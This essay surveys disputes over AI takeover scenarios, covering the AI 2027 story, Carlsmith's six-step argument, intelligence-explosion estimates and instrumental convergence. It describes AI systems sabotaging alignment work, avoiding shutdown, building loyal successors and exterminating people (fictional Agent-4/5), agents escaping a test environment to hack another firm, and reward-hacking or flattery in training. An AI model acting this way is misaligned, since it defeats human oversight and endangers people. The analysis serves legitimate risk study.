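# AI takeover scenarios: what experts dispute about the details, and what the uncertainty means for policy

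## The takeover story and its steps

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's major institutions and resources against human wishes. The worry is about as old as AI research. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* for the Associated Press, traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who take the danger seriously still disagree about nearly every step that would lead to a takeover, and about whether anyone would die as a result.

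### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who stayed at the company backed him, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, wrote that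 developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

Researchers had said such things for years without much public notice, but Coxon's post drew over 150 million views in two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributed the attention partly to an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

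Some sceptics rejected the substance of the takeover story. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments "don't really hold water" and called them sci-fi that helps the labs recruit a certain type of person (*A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, ABC News, 2026). In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport sees the Hugging Face affair as ordinary negligence and suspects that the companies are careless because they believe superintelligence is coming.

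Other critics suspected marketing, because frightening talk might raise a company's valuation or bring regulation that suits the incumbents. This explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before any of his shares vested, as Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported. It could still apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for a company weeks away from a stock market listing. Even a sincere belief in a risk is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

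The journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, whom Forlini quotes, also complained that Coxon was vague, because he offered no proof of specific negligence and no inside information. They wanted evidence about the conduct of two companies. Coxon admitted to a different gap, which such evidence would not have filled. He said he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, and that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

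### One concrete story

The best-known attempt at such a scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. It describes the near future month by month and then splits into two endings. The "race" ending goes like this.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, hands its AI research over to its own AI. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks, and for honesty only where someone could check. Agent-4 ends up with aims nobody intended, which are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. An older AI system that tests Agent-4 finds that its work on some alignment tasks improves when random noise disturbs its processing, which suggests that Agent-4 had been quietly sabotaging the work. A memo leaks to the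 press. An oversight committee of executives and officials weighs this circumstantial evidence against the fact that a Chinese rival is two months behind, and votes 6–4 to continue.

Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims rather than the company's. Agent-5 wins more autonomy every month without a coup, by giving officials and generals excellent advice and lobbying as a corporate lobbyist would. The scenario puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, during a boom, when people are generally optimistic. Over the next year, the American and Chinese systems each persuade their own side's military that it needs new weapons fast, and get factories that make a million robots a month. In 2029, the two systems agree to merge into a joint successor, which inherits the unintended aims of both, while people live on a luxurious universal income. In mid-2030,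 because the remaining humans are in the way of further construction, the successor releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

About two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing, and for most of that time life is better than it has ever been.

### The six steps underneath

Stories like this one share a structure, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out most carefully. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report breaks the case into six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it.

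1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. And its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
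3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and at great cost. Carlsmith suggests a collective $1 trillion of damage as the mark.
5. This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

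The third claim is only that unsafe systems are easier to make than safe ones and tempting to use, so safe systems may still be possible. The fifth claim does not require a single machine ruler, since many systems could compete and bargain with one another and still leave people out. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution runs it. Carlsmith also gave each claim a probability, and people argue about whether that is a sound way to reason.

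*AI 2027* fits the first three steps well. Agent-4 is the capable planner, the race with China provides much of the incentive, and the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. The scenario fits the fourth step less well, because Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, the economy soars, and no trillion-dollar disaster happens before humans lose control. Carlsmith allowed for something close to this. More capable systems can better predict which attempts at gaining power humans would detect and correct, so visible failures might become rarer as the systems improve, even if the underlying problem remains. Expecting the fourth step to be visible before the fifth is therefore a further assumption.

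### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction, existential catastrophe

Carlsmith separated the sixth claim from the fifth because humanity could, at least in principle, lose power without losing everything of value. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain control against human wishes. *Disempowerment* means that humanity loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

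| Case | Takeover | Disempowerment | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems seize control, then build a future that is good for people too | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People knowingly hand decisions to AI for good, and live well | No | Yes | No | No |
| A human group uses AI to design a pathogen, which kills everyone | No | Only because everyone is dead | Yes | Yes |
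| A few people use obedient AI to rule brutally for ever | No | For all but a few | No | Yes |
| The race ending of *AI 2027*, by late 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The benign takeover in the top row is the hardest to believe in. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at the right values by itself. Carlsmith thinks the "intrinsic rightness" of those values is a bad reason to expect this, but he leaves open other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that the systems in charge might be conscious and enjoy their existence. He is more open to the willing handover. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be the right path, provided people choose it with full knowledge of what they are doing, and his argument concerns only power that people lose unintentionally.

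The pathogen row resembles a scenario described by ABC News, from the research organisation RAND. In it, new germs are made in a laboratory with AI's help and released in several places, and humans oversee and carry out the attack. If such an attack killed everyone, no machine would have taken over. The brutal rulers are a darker version of the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain slows down and solves its alignment problem. The resulting superintelligence is loyal to a small committee of executives and officials, who then hold power over everyone else. In the scenario they mostly use it well, but nothing about the technology ensures that they would.

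By definition, a takeover disempowers humanity, and extinction is an existential catastrophe. The claim that a takeover would lead to extinction needs a separate argument. In *AI 2027*, humans go extinct because they occupy land the AI could build on. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that wiping out the whole species would not be easy.

### What a single number hides

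Researchers often sum all this up in one figure, p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People who give this figure differ on dates and on what counts as a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Take two people who both say roughly 10%. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within a decade. Ord's, from 2020, is for an existential catastrophe by 2100; Carlsmith cites it in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Spread evenly over the eight decades from 2020, Ord's 10% comes to about 1.3% per decade. Hubinger's number for the coming decade is then more than seven times as high, and for a narrower outcome. (The even spread is unrealistic, since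 the risk would presumably bunch around the years when very capable systems arrive, so this is only a rough guide to the gap.)

Other well-known estimates are even harder to compare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, but that wording leaves both the outcome and the date open. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, after which "most people could die". He is more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths, which would fall short of extinction. In 2023 he had put about 50% on humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover,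 and either number could have been quoted as his p(doom).

The estimates also get misreported when people repeat them. Within a week of the September posts, Veiga attributed a 10% estimate to Coxon, but Axios attributes it to Hubinger and quotes it as "more than 10%". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, gives a range of 10% to 20% himself, but says that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

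### Uncertainty about the route and about the outcome

Even among people who agree on the outcome, the date and the number, some may be unsure about the route, meaning how a catastrophe would happen, and others about the outcome, meaning whether it would happen at all. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, expresses both kinds of uncertainty. It calls the likelihood, nature and timing of losing control of AI "unusually ambiguous".

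Someone can be confident about the outcome of a takeover without knowing the steps that lead to it. The AI Futures Project compares its guesses about a superhuman system's strategy to predicting the moves of a chess player much better than oneself. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be fairly sure who will win without knowing how the game will go. The group has already changed the steps in its own scenario. In AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the fictional company OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it, because by early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead in the real industry.

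A scenario can also be easy to picture but unlikely, such as AI setting off a nuclear war. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards built into command and control. They thought this might change if militaries bring AI into the decision-making chain.

In the chess comparison, the beginner knows that the grandmaster is stronger and is trying to win. Both points are in dispute for AI, so someone who doubts them has no reason to be persuaded by the analogy.

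Carlsmith's steps help to sort the doubts. In the discussion of the *Draft report* he said that nearly any catastrophe of this kind would involve the last three: AI seeks power, succeeds against humanity as a whole, and the result is a disaster. It could still happen if the second and third steps were false, for example if somebody without a strong incentive built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Even so, he would be much less worried if any step proved false. But a doubt about incentives may apply to only one of several routes to catastrophe, while a doubt about whether AI would seek power, or whether people could stop it, applies to all of them.

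## How capable AI would become, and how fast

In *AI 2027*, people lose control because Agent-4 becomes better than its overseers at the work that matters before anyone has learned how to check it. Most takeover stories rely on the same two claims, that AI will greatly exceed people at the abilities that bring power, and that this could happen faster than companies and governments can respond. Either could be true without the other. If AI overtook people over fifty years, they would have time to make and correct many mistakes. If it improved very quickly but stalled at the level of a competent engineer, it would disrupt the job market but couldn't outwit a government.

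### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined because, he said, such debates are a spectator sport, and he put his arguments in writing instead in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which begins with the question of what intelligence is.

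Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power. He says they place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on one scale, then extend it to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Robbins (2026) summarizes the dispute as "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on Pinker's exchange with Alexander.

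Alexander replies that his argument requires nothing so ambitious. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to expect that to happen at today's level or just below the human level. He also points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern attributed to a "general factor". Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. Alexander sees one in AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

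This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Each GPT had more computing power and training than the one before, so almost any two skills would rise together across the generations, as a child's height and vocabulary do. Alexander's stronger point is that many of these skills improved even though no one trained the models specifically for them.

The strongest argument against Pinker is the record, which has contradicted his doubt that AI would keep getting broadly better. In 2022 GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. In 2023 he noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid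 flow.

His point about unevenness still holds, since the same agents can do one research task well and fail at a similar one. His point about knowledge also holds, because reasoning alone can settle a mathematical problem like Navier–Stokes but can't establish whether a new drug works.

Neither objection refutes the claim about AI's level of capability. Carlsmith's first step requires only that AI outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, not that it know everything or that intelligence fit on a single scale. The answer to "Smarter at what?" is then those tasks, and one can check AI's performance ability by ability.

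It is harder to say how far AI could surpass people. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk from AI, argues that there is no ceiling at the human level and that AI would probably pass that level quickly. It cites Go, where within about a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for results from the outside world. Mathematics and much of programming are similar, because a computer can check the answers. Running a country or a war is different, so success in the first kind of task is only partial evidence about the second.

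### The feedback loop

The claim about speed rests mainly on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that was better than human engineers at designing machines could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same. Rapid AI progress that feeds itself in this way is called an *intelligence explosion*. Whether the process would speed up or peter out depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

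Suppose AI does all AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and progress comes only from better software. Software is twice as good if it lets the same chips do twice as much research. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

Each doubling of that total takes twice as much new work as the one before, but the AI workforce has also grown by a factor of 2^r. Each round therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, so rounds get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. If the first round takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

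| r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Software after four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4 times as good |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16 times as good |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months | 28 times as good |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 256 times as good |

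If r stayed at 2, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months. That cannot happen, so either r must fall as the easy improvements run out or the software must reach some limit. Software could still improve a great deal before either happens.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this loop in several papers in 2025. Its central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a wide range on either side. The table shows that progress would accelerate at this value, though only mildly at first, and that it would slow down if the true value were modestly lower.

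The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the whole idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his arguments is that good ideas get harder to find. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of researchers it took to keep doubling the density of computer chips on schedule rose about eighteenfold. That is a real cost, but the model above already includes it, because every round takes twice as much work. And the same history implies a high r. Chip density doubled some 20 times over the period while the research workforce doubled just over four times, which makes r roughly 5. (Chips are not software, and chipmakers also spent more and more on factories, so this figure does not carry over to AI.)

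Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. The table's last column measures how much research the software can do, which is a poor guide to how clever it is. Software that is 256 times as good might be only a few steps smarter. But steady gains took chess programs from weak amateur level to well beyond the world champion, so the objection applies more to how suddenly AI would improve than to how capable it would eventually become.

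### What could slow the loop down

AI does not yet do all the research, and the work it cannot do limits the overall pace. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the same point about the company's own researchers: as automation spreads, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of their effort and become the bottleneck. The remaining tenth would shrink as AI improved, but any essential task that stayed out of reach would still limit the pace.

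Computing power is a harder constraint to get around, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that making every researcher ten times as fast would only double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used in training, so doubling the pace through software alone means making software progress perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding software improvements, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

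The same assumption lowers r. Historical estimates come from years when the numbers of researchers and chips grew together, so any estimate of r has to correct for the growth in chips. If the number of chips stayed fixed, and researchers and chips mattered equally, the return to labour alone would be half as large, and an apparent r of 1.6 would really be 0.8.

Those who expect an explosion answer that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and that better researchers waste fewer of them. This helps less if some ideas can be tested only in the largest training runs. Cotra's formula also favours an explosion in one respect, because in it extra labour always adds some progress, however few chips there are. If every discovery instead needed a minimum amount of computing power, a fixed supply of chips would put a hard limit on progress. Nobody has run AI research with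 a thousand times the labour and the same chips, so the choice between these formulas remains largely a guess.

The need to interact with the physical world also slows progress, though it affects some kinds more than others. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip design, or expands chip production. The chip loops need laboratories and factories, while the software loop needs little beyond existing data centres, which is why most arguments for a very fast intelligence explosion focus on it. An AI produced by the software loop would still have to learn about diseases or armies by observing them, as Pinker says, and would still need some means of acting on the world.

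### AI doing AI research in 2026

In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* described the intelligence explosion as an idea still without empirical validation after sixty years. Within a year there was good evidence for the first step, in which AI speeds up AI research.

The most important evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

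Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted material, notes that her tenfold estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This agreement offers limited reassurance. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

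OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete individual research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

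These percentages depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The figures understate progress if people delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstate the agents' ability if people delegate only what they expect to succeed. OpenAI's September data had similar limits. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and only where the outcome was clear. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which results to pursue.

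By late 2026, AI was doing a large amount of AI research, but people were still directing it. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. A doubled pace of research could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the result of a large one-off improvement in tools. Telling them apart would require seeing whether the speed-up keeps growing.

### How soon

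The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, took METR's findings as a sign that it would. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

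They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating from the recent rate of progress puts the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, even with no further acceleration. Extrapolating from staff members' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, but the date moves later if they also assume that the speed-up was 1.2-fold in May.

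The methods look independent but share much of their evidence, especially METR's estimate and the reports of Anthropic's staff. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure at the lower end would weaken the case considerably. The forecasts also change a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after progress was faster than expected. The authors say they do not yet know why their main model failed to predict the latest jump.

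A broader group expects much slower progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI specialists, generalist forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") and members of the public. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful, non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

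Different definitions cannot explain the gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts. The AI Futures milestone requires more skill, since AI must beat the top experts, yet AI Futures expects it far sooner. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered six months before METR published its findings.

The panel has also tended to underestimate near-term progress. In its fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score means solving five problems, since the test had only 15. In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able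 to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before that survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These misses justify moving the panel's dates earlier, but not replacing 2050 with 2027. Forecasters can underestimate test scores and still be right that getting from passing tests to doing every job takes a long time. Even unadjusted, the panel's forecast implies about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039, after allowing for the chance that it never arrives this century. That is too high to treat the arrival of very capable AI as a problem for another generation.

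### What speed changes

When AI progress doubles in pace, investigations and laws that take as long as before fall behind. During METR's eleven-week on-site investigation, Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate and made about five months' worth of progress by the old measure. A law that takes two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of progress by the same measure.

Rapid AI progress would first reduce the time people have to notice faults. People learn how a system misbehaves by using it, and if its successor arrives before they have learned this, they are always studying the previous model. They would also have less time to correct faults. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Such a repair depends on the system still being the one that matters when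 the work is finished. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that if systems can build their own successors, the methods for monitoring them and shaping their behaviour matter much more. An uncorrected fault could then pass from one generation to the next.

AI can also speed up defence, including safety research and security work. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research. But it also says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace, and in September its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Much of defence also depends on slower work in the physical world. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate billions. The same delays would hold back an AI that needed its own factories or laboratories.

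## Whether AI would seek power over people

An AI system could outperform people at everything and still leave them in charge if it had no reason to take power. The usual argument that it would have a reason is that power is a means to other ends, so an AI could seek it without malice or a desire to dominate. Carlsmith built his six steps on this idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defends the strongest version in *The Problem*, where Bensinger and colleagues reason roughly as follows.

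1. Training AI for long, difficult tasks produces systems that pursue goals.
2. Those goals will differ from the ones the developers intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and by a system that nobody shuts down or alters.
4. A capable system with the wrong goals therefore has a reason to take power from people, who hold the resources and the off switch.

The third claim is usually called *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. MIRI can therefore predict a conflict without predicting the AI's final goal. But the fourth claim establishes only that the AI has a reason to take over, much as a commuter has a reason to own a helicopter but usually has stronger reasons not to buy one. Whether a takeover follows depends on how the AI's reason compares with all its reasons against, and much of the disagreement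 is about this comparison.

### Would AI systems pursue goals?

Bensinger and colleagues say a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards a particular outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which adjusts its moves when an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. They argue that long tasks in an unpredictable world require this kind of persistence, so companies that want AI to do such tasks will end up building it in. On their account, such a system would treat a person who tries to stop or retrain it as another obstacle.

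Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for the research group AI Impacts, objects that "goal-directed" covers two kinds of system. One kind scores every possible state of the world and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It would have some reason to control everything, since anything might affect the score. The other kind only tends to bring about a particular outcome in ordinary circumstances, as a thermostat does. Grace imagines a range of thermostats, from an ordinary one, to one that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

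AI could be useful without going nearly as far as the mining empire. Grace describes a system that helps Walmart make money by planning and forecasting as a businessperson would, without ever looking for strange new ways to profit. Buyers of AI might even prefer such a system, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

Grace also described a possible future in which people mostly want AI that turns an input into an output, like an image generator, and agents are a small part of the economy. That now looks unlikely, because the leading companies are building agents for tasks that would take a person hours or days. Her distinction still holds, though, because an agent can be very persistent within a task without pursuing any single outcome across every situation.

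### Would they be the wrong goals?

Engineers build a modern AI system by writing a procedure that adjusts an enormous network of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals directly, and they cannot read the resulting goals off the numbers. Bensinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but it produced humans who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI could acquire aims that match the intended ones during training but diverge from them later.

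MIRI distinguishes between failures of *outer alignment*, where developers choose a bad target, and failures of *inner alignment*, where they choose a good target but training does not instil it. Bensinger and colleagues think inner alignment is the more basic problem, because nobody yet has a reliable way to give an AI any particular goal.

Critics reply that today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, a much richer source of information than natural selection had. Grace compares this to computer-generated faces. Someone drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a system trained on many photographs almost never does. Similarly, someone listing human values from memory might leave out something essential, but a system that learns them from examples might get them nearly right. That could be good enough, because people's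 values differ too, and an AI whose values fell within the human range might rule no worse than a stranger would.

Ivan Vendrov writes that a researcher known as Davidad once had one of the most complete plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. Davidad now thinks current models are grasping a natural concept of the good so firmly that letting them improve themselves would do more good than harm. Paul Christiano, by contrast, has become more worried. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

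An AI could know what people value without acting on it, which is a problem for the hopeful views. Anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but an AI's good answers on an ethics test show only that it knows which answers people want. Grace acknowledges that if training happened to produce a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share the intended goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

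Training also no longer relies only on human text and human ratings. Developers now reward agents for succeeding at tasks, often as judged by automated graders, which can be fooled. Human ratings have a similar weakness. Bensinger and colleagues note that training on them rewards whatever answers people will rate highly, which already produces flattery, and that the method breaks down once people cannot fully understand what the system proposes.

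This explains how the second premise could come true. Whenever cheating earns a higher score than honest work, training strengthens whatever produced the cheating. A system trained this way could understand human values perfectly and still treat the people who check its work as obstacles to a high score. Whether it would also seek power over people depends on how far it would go to get that score, and on whether it cares about anything after the current task ends.

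### Is the reason strong enough?

Grace says that taking over the universe would probably help her find good romance, one of her own goals, if it took no effort. But it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea is absurd for nearly every human goal. An AI might find conquest easier than a person would, but it would have to be easier by enough to turn a ridiculous plan into the best one available. This is even less likely if the AI's goals are short-term. For example, a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the game gathering resources.

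Grace also applies the same argument to corporations. Large companies can do things that no individual could, they pursue goals that differ slightly from the public's, and they seek power. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. One could answer that companies consist of people and are not very clever. Grace says the argument about AI would then have to include those differences as premises.

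Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. In a simple version of the argument, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which keeps three other outcomes within reach. If the four outcomes are given values at random, the agent must stay on to reach the best one three times in four. If staying on keeps 999 outcomes within reach, the probability rises to 99.9%. Most possible goals therefore favour keeping options open. But training does not pick goals at random, and staying switched on is very different from overthrowing a government. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much such theorems can support.

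*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. This seems right about what the premises prove on their own. Even if power is useful for most goals, it does not follow that most AI systems would disempower humanity to get it.

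In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) defend the argument for AI risk. They hold that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. MIRI argues that taking power becomes easier as a system grows more capable. A superintelligence could easily remove people and would have reason to, if only because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. That would answer Grace's objection about the difficulty of taking power, but it also means that the argument that AI would want power depends heavily on showing that it could take it.

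### When seeking power would be rational

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith concedes that instrumental convergence is often described too vaguely, including in some of his own earlier work. He replaces it with a list of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

Some of the conditions concern the AI's ability to act as an agent, which requires it to make plans, stick to them, and understand the world well enough to see what power would bring. Others concern its motives. It must care at least a little about the results of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to benefit from stolen computing power. Carlsmith thinks developers are on course to build agents that meet these conditions or come close.

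Carlsmith is much less sure about incentives. An AI would go rogue only if doing so looked better to it overall than its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She would weigh the money against her current job, the punishment if she is caught, her conscience and the odds of getting away with it.

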